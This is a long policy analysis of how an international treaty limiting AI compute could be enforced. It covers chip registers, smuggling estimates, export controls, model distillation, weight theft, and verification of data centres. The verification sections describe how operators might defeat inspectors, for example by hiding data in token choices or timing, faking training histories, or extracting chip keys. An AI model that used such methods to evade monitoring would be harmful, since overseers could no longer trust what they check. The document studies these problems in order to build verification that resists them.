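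China's willingness to sign is easier to explain than America's. In the scenario, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie improves its position, while the United States gives up its lead. But a trailing state also tends to gain more by cheating, as Roussel and colleagues showed with their models, so China may also be more tempted to break the agreement.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the planners wrongly assume governments would accept an arrangement because inspectors could check it. The plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia without accounting for either host's own views. Friedman also thinks that deliberately vulnerable data centres would make a crisis more dangerous. A country that expected to lose its chips might attack first, and a false alarm could lead both sides to destroy very valuable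 equipment. Nuclear deterrence works differently, because a country can still retaliate after losing many of its weapons.

This is probably the strongest objection to the plan. Alexander's article answers only part of it, by explaining why China might sign and why other countries matter less. A possible defence is that leaders might stay calmer because losing data centres is much less terrible than losing cities, but they might also be readier to attack for the same reason.

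Other critics think the plan does too little about algorithms. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's proposal, a commenter wanted to restrict publication of algorithmic advances, in case someone discovered a method that made modest hardware dangerous. One of the planners replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to it if there was enough political will. The planner also said a much longer pause, which the project calls Plan S, might be even better than Plan A.

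### Declarations and audits without a halt

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a much more modest arrangement as his reference case. States could still carry out large training runs, but they would have to declare them and let others monitor them. A member would cheat by hiding a large run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would therefore only have to find a large undeclared run, without deciding whether a model was dangerous or whether a military project had a civilian use.

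Such a regime requires less political will, because nobody has to give up a model. A country staying out also does less damage, since members can keep developing AI themselves. But members would know only what their intelligence services could discover about the outsider's work.

Even modest checks can be hard to agree on. Daley begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions differed mainly over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered up to three, and the United States had come down to seven. They signed a partial ban that year without settling the number.

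The main weakness of a declaration regime is that a state can declare a dangerous training run and then complete it. If the danger comes from superintelligence itself, rivals would gain only a warning. The best argument for the regime is that a warning is still useful, and that governments would learn to inspect data centres before a stricter limit depended on inspections. That argument is much weaker if superintelligence is only two or three years away.

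Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly go beyond disclosure in their proposal for the law and policy journal Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

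A state may prefer mutual restraint and still cheat because it expects its rival to cheat. The second article responds that if auditors can confirm the restraint, neither side has to take it on trust. That is a good answer for work the auditors can see, but it is less convincing for a secret programme, because a state that hides one will not invite an auditor in. An argument about what is rational for the two leading countries also may not apply to a third that hopes to catch up while they hold back.

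This approach requires more political will than declarations do, because both governments must accept real constraints. But it may require less courage than MIRI's halt, since a government that believes the argument would be acting in its own interest.

### How a treaty reaches companies

A state passes its treaty obligations on to companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to forbid people and companies within its jurisdiction from doing what the state itself may not do, to back this ban with criminal law, and to appoint a national authority to deal with the inspectors. The MIRI agreement similarly contains a promise to obey the limit and a promise to make others obey it.

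Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state generally cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law, even if its parliament refused to pass the act needed to comply. American courts often will not apply a treaty to private companies until Congress has passed such an act, so the United States could be bound internationally by a treaty limiting AI training while its companies remained legally free to exceed the limits.

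The US Constitution would also restrict what Congress could pass. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a government block on speech before anyone has heard it, which courts are very reluctant to allow. A treaty would not remove the problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. A limit on chips or training runs should be easier to defend because it restricts the use of machines. This is another reason to prefer limits on compute.

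Governments can restrict AI models quickly when they want to. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in the same month the administration put de facto limits on deploying Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. These measures concerned the use and release of models, and stopping a secret training run would be harder. Still, they make it difficult for the US government to argue that it has no power over its companies, and the Chinese government could hardly argue that either.

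A state's responsibility for a company's violation depends on the state's part in it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for what a company does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Proving control can be difficult, because the International Court of Justice has asked for evidence that the state directed the particular operation. Owning shares in a laboratory or paying for some of its research would probably not be enough to prove control.

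Even if a company acts without the state's involvement, the state may have failed in its duty to police it. In a 2007 case about the Genocide Convention, the International Court of Justice held that states must make a serious effort to prevent genocide but need not succeed. The duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk or should have learned of it. If a similar standard applied to an AI agreement, a government that was genuinely deceived would not be in breach, but one that deliberately avoided finding out might be.

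Treaty drafters can make this easier to prove. *Article IV* requires each state to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" as well as its own. If inspectors found an unreported run in that range, they could establish a breach of the reporting duty without proving who ordered it. The rule would be hard on a government that made an honest effort and missed a run, so it works best if a state that quickly stops the run and admits the mistake suffers little for it.

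### When the government is the violator

National law adds very little when the government itself breaks the agreement, because the investigators answer to that government. A judge might order them to act, but only if someone with the right to sue knew about the project and could bring the evidence to court. Legislators might learn of the project through secret briefings, but secrecy rules could keep them from telling anyone, and some might approve of it.

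A treaty's designers can reduce this dependence on the host government. The treaty should cover military and intelligence work, because the exemptions in today's AI laws would otherwise let a state move a forbidden project into its defence ministry. Inspectors should be able to enter declared data centres without asking the host for permission each time. Staff should be able to report violations to people outside their own country, though no treaty can fully protect those who stay there. Supplier countries can also withhold new chips, which works even if the violator's courts and regulators do nothing.

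These measures rely on other states wanting to expose the violation, and they may not always want to. In the discussion of Plan A, one participant imagined a very efficient algorithm known only to the American and Chinese governments. Both could then secretly run powerful systems on hardware too small for the other to find. Each would hold back only if it feared its own system enough to refuse to run it even while suspecting that the other was running one. An agreement can start with much less fear, since at first each government needs only to prefer a verified limit to a race.

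## Accounting for AI chips and stopping diversion

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so most plans for enforcing a compute limit start with a chip account, which records every AI chip's owner and location. Diversion means moving a chip so that the account no longer covers it, or selling it to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to relying on searches for secret data centres, which may fail, especially if developers spread their training across many small sites.

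### Building the account

Accounting for AI chips starts with deciding which chips to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cover AI accelerators, the specialised processors used in data centres, but leave out ordinary processors and gaming cards. This keeps the register manageable, but a state could buy gaming cards in bulk and modify them for AI. Purchases on that scale would probably attract attention.

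Counting new chips starts at the factory. A factory prints many chips on each silicon wafer, and some of them don't work. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and reports that 70% of the chips work. It should ship 420,000. If 75% actually work, the factory has 30,000 undeclared working chips. Inspectors therefore need to count the rejects and watch the factory destroy them.

Inspectors could count chips a second time at the packaging stage, when a factory joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory made by other companies. An H100 uses five stacks, so 30,000 undeclared H100s would need 150,000 stacks, and the memory makers' sales would exceed what the declared chips required. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how to estimate the logic chips, memory and packaging that AI processors use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry,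 does this for economic research, but inspectors could do the same with the suppliers' own records.

A register would then list each finished chip, its buyer and the data centre that installed it. If the seller, the shipper and the buyer each reported a transfer, one false report would not match the other two. Owners should also have to hand over broken chips, because otherwise they could explain any missing chip by claiming it had broken.

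Existing chips are harder to count because nobody registered them when they left the factory. Inspectors would have to start by comparing owners' declarations with sales records. A government that saw an agreement coming could also move chips to a secret site before the count began.

Once the register exists, inspectors can check it by visiting data centres and comparing serial numbers for a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips listed at a site are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for a 95% chance. Sampling is a good way to catch a large diversion from a declared site, but it cannot detect chips that never entered the register.

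### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Visits could start immediately, and inspectors could leave cameras behind to check that the chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look much nearer.

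The method's weakness is that someone could extract the key from the chip and have another device answer from the approved location while the chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this method.

Even a secure version would give only a rough location, which has the advantage of revealing less about the owner. It could show that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had not moved to Beijing, but not whether a chip in Virginia was in its declared building or at a military site 20 kilometres away. An agreement between states would therefore still need visits.

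### How far the narrow supply chain helps

ASML, TSMC and three memory makers dominate the industry, so inspectors could track most new chips through a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because the work is too complex and the plant would be too large to hide. If much simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory would be more feasible.

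China's own chip industry weakens the argument. Huawei designs AI processors, and the Chinese company SMIC can manufacture them without ASML's most advanced machines. Other governments cannot halt this production by cutting off China's access to TSMC, and without an agreement they cannot send inspectors to count the chips.

China's output of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. IFP, an American think tank, expected China's production to reach 1–2% of the American total in 2026. But even 4% would be 600,000 H100-equivalents if Nvidia ships 15 million in a year. China's memory makers also plan to expand, which would make the three foreign suppliers less useful as a check on its chip production.

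The United States would be hard to check for similar reasons. Nvidia, AMD and Google design their chips there, TSMC and Intel both have advanced factories there, and Micron, one of the three memory makers, is an American company. Chinese inspectors would depend on records that the US government could classify.

### What the published figures add up to

Public data already allow a rough account of who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates ownership from company disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories. They call the units chips, but the figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from a chip's speed at 8-bit precision.

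| Frontier AI chips at the end of 2025 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 |
| Traced to a particular company | 15.7 |
| Not traced to a particular company | 4.5 |
| of which attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 |
| of which other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced. That seems reasonable, because many of the other owners are probably ordinary small cloud companies.

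Epoch AI has since revised its data. On 15 April 2026 it corrected an error that had added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the "other" category, and on 30 April it added smuggled chips to China's total, with a median estimate of 660,000. If the table predates both changes, and the smuggled chips were previously counted among the other owners' chips, China's total rises to about 1.8 million and the other owners' falls to about 1.7 million. China would then have about 9% of the world's AI compute, close to the 10% that Epoch AI later found by a different method, using customs records and estimates of China's own production.

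ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure, about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, because it includes computing power that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds. A colleague at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million, but said this method involved more guesswork.

Knowing who owns a chip does not tell us where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it had searched only for large buildings. It also counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. If a government secretly rented 50,000 chips from Amazon, Epoch AI would still count them as Amazon's.

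Official inspectors should do better than outside researchers because they could demand confidential sales records. Plan A estimates that they would find 98.5% of existing chips. This estimate relies on such records and, according to Astral Codex Ten, on most chips being in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape MIRI's agreement, either as chips hidden before it began or as pooled gaming cards. The researcher expects the number to fall as chips wear out.

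These estimates are compatible. A count that missed 1.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would leave about 300,000 unaccounted for, which is within the MIRI researcher's range. But both estimates assume that governments want the count to succeed and will pay for intrusive checks, and nobody has tried such a count.

Even a small diversion of chips could matter. At 40% utilisation, 300,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^27 operations in a little over three months. Far fewer would be enough to exceed a lower limit, such as the one in MIRI's draft.

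The total to which these percentages apply is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it will be about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and 1.5% of that is 750,000. This is a strong reason to start registering chips early, even before governments agree on a limit. Inspectors can follow registered chips from the factory, but they have to search for every chip sold before the register opened.

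Hiding the same percentage of chips would also create a greater risk for China than for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If each country hid 1.5% of its share of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have 540,000 hidden and China 75,000. China would have good reason to demand a stricter count of American chips.

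### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in October 2023. The American think tank CNAS (2025) and the research groups ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have estimated how many chips smugglers moved despite the controls.

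| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators detect a quarter of all diverted compute, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud found similar detection rates. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

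The second method starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds some for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The result is about 700,000 chips.

The two results are close, but this only modestly supports either, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Two cases also account for almost 90% of the compute in the list of missing chips, so the total would change a lot if either allegation proved wrong. The three organisations' estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. It is fairly safe to conclude that smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

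Trade statistics offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large, and smugglers had a strong motive to mislabel servers.

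The profits help explain why the trade continued. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times their original price. If a broker buys servers for $100 million, resells them for $150 million, and loses only the servers if caught, then by the earlier deterrence formula the chance of detection must exceed 50/(50 + 100), or 33%, to deter the broker. Epoch AI's median assumption is 25%. Prison sentences lower the required chance of detection, but only for people prosecutors can reach.

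### The prosecutions and Nvidia's defence

The cases below are mostly allegations that courts had not yet tested when Epoch AI compiled its list in April 2026.

| Case | Chips | Value | Outcome by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees, United States | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion | Indictment |
| Three people in Singapore | About 15,600 H100s | $390 million | Arrests |
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 | About $160 million, including attempts | Plea deal |
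| ALX Solutions, United States | About 1,600 H100s | Not in Epoch AI's list | Charges |
| Janford Realtor, United States | 400 A100s | Not in Epoch AI's list | Charges |

Supermicro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that some of its employees sent $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company, and that the front company passed most of it to brokers who shipped it to China. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

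Nvidia's check of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembled the work of a chip inspector. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing processors might be in China, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. A register of every transfer would have made them much easier to trace.

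One inspection is not enough. A broker's order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the installation in person, but Epoch AI counts all 2,400 as smuggled. The seller needs to inspect the chips again later or monitor their location between inspections.

Nvidia long denied that diversion was a problem. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of it and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him. That July the Financial Times found that Chinese distributors had sold over $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. Nvidia repeated its denial, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

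On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

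Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes a Republican senator's demand for Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asks why the government let Nvidia put profits before national security. Both questions matter for a compute limit because a seller that gains from every sale has little reason to look hard for suspicious customers unless someone else checks.

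### Chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei got around the controls by obtaining chips made by TSMC, rather than by smuggling finished Nvidia chips. The United States had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Officials later told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million such chips and that Huawei had them all.

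Each of them is about 40% as fast as an H100 on paper, so two million would amount to about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei would lose some when assembling processors, but this one failure may have let through as much compute as all the smuggling of Nvidia's chips. TSMC knew how many chips it had made but had recorded the wrong buyer, so an accurate count at the factory would not have helped without a check on the customer.

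American rules now require factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or good evidence shows otherwise. In November 2026, the Commerce Department narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre in another country. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed this. Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide could rent about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and that Chinese customers might be using between 670,000 and all 9 million. The upper figure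 is a theoretical limit, since other customers rent chips too.

The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, says the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to avoid the limits on shipping chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

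"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each value. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would complete 10^24 operations in under six weeks. The threshold might therefore slow a company that wants to train a frontier model, but it would not enforce a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

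A customer might also rent from several unconnected companies and stay below the threshold at each. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a provider can't easily see what its customers rent elsewhere. Enforcing the rule will depend on providers finding out who their customers are and who owns them.

The rule may still have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

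### What the Chinese government did

There is good evidence that China's central government tolerated the smuggling, but no public proof that it organised it. Lawyers quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times story, said Chinese law allows people to buy and sell the restricted chips if they pay the border tariffs. Reporters for two American newspapers each found at least 70 distributors in 2024. Quartz described plans by Chinese companies to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in about three dozen data centres in western China, projects so large that officials would have had trouble overlooking them.

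After Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its weaker H20 chip in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of it. This makes it hard to believe that the government was unable to act against the trade in more powerful chips.

The main suggestion of a more direct state role concerns Megaspeed. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect that a former executive of the company, with whom Huang had a relationship, has connections to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the former executive is a Chinese asset. Even if the suspicion were correct, it would not prove that the state directed Megaspeed's purchases.

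Because China never accepted the American controls, the smuggling is poor evidence of whether it would keep a treaty it had signed. The smuggling is better evidence of how well the United States can make companies and middlemen obey, especially abroad, and that record is mixed. By Epoch AI's median estimate, about 3% of the world's AI compute was diverted to China, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. But there was no complete register of chips, and American inspectors could not search for the smuggled ones inside China.

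A treaty could improve on this, because China would have to forbid the possession of unregistered chips and let inspectors look for them. Brokers would then find it hard to keep advertising the chips in public. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it could use the same brokers and tell its customs officers not to interfere. The US government would not need smugglers, because it could buy undeclared chips from a factory on its own territory, and no foreign customs office would have a record of them.

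### Copied models and stolen weights

Even a perfect account of AI chips would miss some ways to gain a model's abilities without the chips used to train it. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model can learn from those outputs without repeating all the computation behind them, so a developer may reach a given ability with much less compute than was assumed when a threshold was set.

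On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

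Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation usually requires a better model to learn from, so it would be a smaller problem under a worldwide halt than under Plan A, where companies would keep releasing stronger models. Developers can look for customers who request suspiciously many answers, but a customer can spread the requests over many accounts.

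Stealing a model's weights saves even more compute, because the thief does not have to train anything. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft could run such a model, though only for a limited number of users.

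The United States created an export control on some model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it. Stealing weights is still a crime, so the change matters more for companies that might transfer them willingly. Plan A proposes protecting weights physically, by limiting data centres' outside connections so severely that copying a model over the network would take decades, and by searching people for storage devices when they enter or leave. This could work against foreign spies, but a government could order a company on its own territory to hand over a copy.

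## Checking declared data centres without exposing their secrets

A chip register records which building holds which chips, but not what the chips compute. To learn that, inspectors need access to the site or its records, and that access can reveal far more than whether the operator obeys the rules.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. A state wants its rival to be open enough to show whether it is complying, but that openness may also reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Satellites and spies avoid the problem when they can check compliance from outside. The problem is worst when checking needs the host's cooperation and the same site is used for both permitted and forbidden work.

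According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the severity of this problem depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a forbidden use of a technology from a permitted one, and on how closely the technology is integrated with the rest of the economy. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above. Biotechnology is much harder to inspect, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

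Daley places AI data centres between these two cases. A large cluster is easy to recognise by its power supply, cooling and thousands of chips. But the same chips can do a forbidden training run one week and serve a chatbot the next, and the same building may also handle intelligence analysis. Once inspectors have to judge what the chips are doing, a data centre is probably more like the fermenter than the silo. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise computing power, which sites do secret work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

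Daley therefore wants inspection systems to have "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. The host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that they will ignore what they should not see. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a state.

A host that fears spying may supply less data. The inspecting side is then less certain and asks for more access, which alarms the host further. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can find a hidden training run in the data may also find other information, and the host has to consider what future AI could extract from stored records. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI clusters away from sensitive sites where possible. This leaves less to expose, but it can't help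 where the armed forces use the cluster.

### What an inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task at a declared site into two main questions, whether the declared work was what the operator said it was and whether it accounts for all the computing the site could have done. The first question covers an operator who describes a forbidden training run as weather simulation, and the second covers one who describes every declared job honestly but runs an undeclared one at night. Inspectors need a good answer to both, since a violator will choose whichever check is weaker.

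They would also have to confirm that the declared work obeys the rule. Under a compute limit this is fairly easy, because they can read the size of a training run from a declaration they have already checked.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches, to be used alongside whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. They designed these approaches to catch activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but the strictest limits can be broken with less. A thousand H100s running for about a month could break the 10^24 FLOP ban in MIRI's draft treaty.

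### Security features inside the chips

Some AI chips already have versions of features an inspector would want. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets an agreed program process encrypted data without revealing the data to anyone, and produces a digital signature that confirms which program ran.

A chip could keep its own records. The operator would load a job and label the model, the data and the type of work. Approved software would check these labels against what the chip did and issue a certificate signed with a secret key inside the chip. The chip would also store a running count of its certificates, so that the operator could not delete one unnoticed. Inspectors could check the certificates without seeing the model.

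Part of this already works. In a demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the method could be used at scale today and is probably good enough for commercial models. But he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China, because companies designed it for commercial customers.

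The record of such features supports his doubt. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Fixing a hardware flaw often requires replacing the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 20 million H100s.

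A more ambitious version would make chips slow down unless they regularly received a licence confirming that they had complied. This would enforce the limit as well as check it, and would affect chips that inspectors had never found. But whoever issued the licences could cripple another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Taps on the network

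Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors could attach devices to the cables between them. Each device would copy a random sample of the traffic, including the small programs that tell a chip what to do. Inspectors would re-run some of these programs on secure machines, then compare the traffic with what the declared job should have produced.

Taps do not rely on the chip's own reports being accurate, but the most useful places for them are hard to reach. Links between individual chips carry terabytes per second through proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign to fit a tap. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and are easier to modify, but a tap there misses traffic inside a server. Either kind of tap would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, and some would fill it in a tenth of a second, so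 they could store only samples. Showing from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the taps at the edge of the site instead. The proposed device computes a hash of all data entering or leaving. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, but does not reveal them. The inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later pick some and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

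Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light in the fibres, so each side can check what the other's equipment sends. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the device needs. An operator could hide messages in parts of each data packet or in the timing, so the device rewrites those parts and evens out the timing.

This design would not stop a forbidden training run, but it would make the finished model hard to move off the site. The largest remaining gap is in the answers that a model gives to customers, because an operator could encode a message in the choice between equally plausible words. Re-running the answers would catch most of this, but tiny rounding differences between runs would still let an operator hide about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips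 could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of that gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software for this in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. But a government that wanted help with military planning, for example, might not need to remove the model from the building. It could send out short answers, which are much easier to hide than the model itself.

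### Re-running samples of the work

In the remaining approach, inspectors repeat small parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same result, and use sensors to judge whether the site did anything else. This requires neither trustworthy chips nor taps between them.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed re-running as a way to enforce rules on AI training, building on an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. In his plan, chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, the developer would keep a detailed record of the training, and inspectors would check that the recorded training produced those weights. Baker and colleagues keep the re-running but add power meters and other external sensors, so that the check doesn't have to rely on a record made by the operator's own chips.

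A developer normally saves copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Inspectors would choose random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, rerun the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and see whether it produced the later one. If a run had 10,000 intervals between checkpoints, repeating 300 would take about 3% of the original computing. As with missing chips, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of exposing an operator who falsified 1% of the intervals.

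They would do this in a trusted cluster, a small set of machines that both sides help to secure. The inspectors supply and guard the computers. The host controls the room around them, including every cable and everyone who leaves, and lets out only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". Harack suggests using a neutral data centre, and points out that inspectors have secrets too. A test of whether a model can explain how to make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who saw it in advance could train the model to pass.

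An operator could also try to fake a training history by joining pieces of different runs, or by ordering the data so that training reached weights it had prepared in advance. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed defences such as a random starting point, a random data order and a check that the model best remembers the data it saw most recently. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but warn that they have had little testing. They also describe another trick, in which code that looks like training overwrites the weights with values stored in the data.

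Re-running can show that a declared job is genuine, but not that it was the only one.

### A compute-accounting example

To look for missing work, inspectors would estimate how much computing the site could have done and subtract the declared jobs. Consider a site with 10,000 H100s over 120 days:

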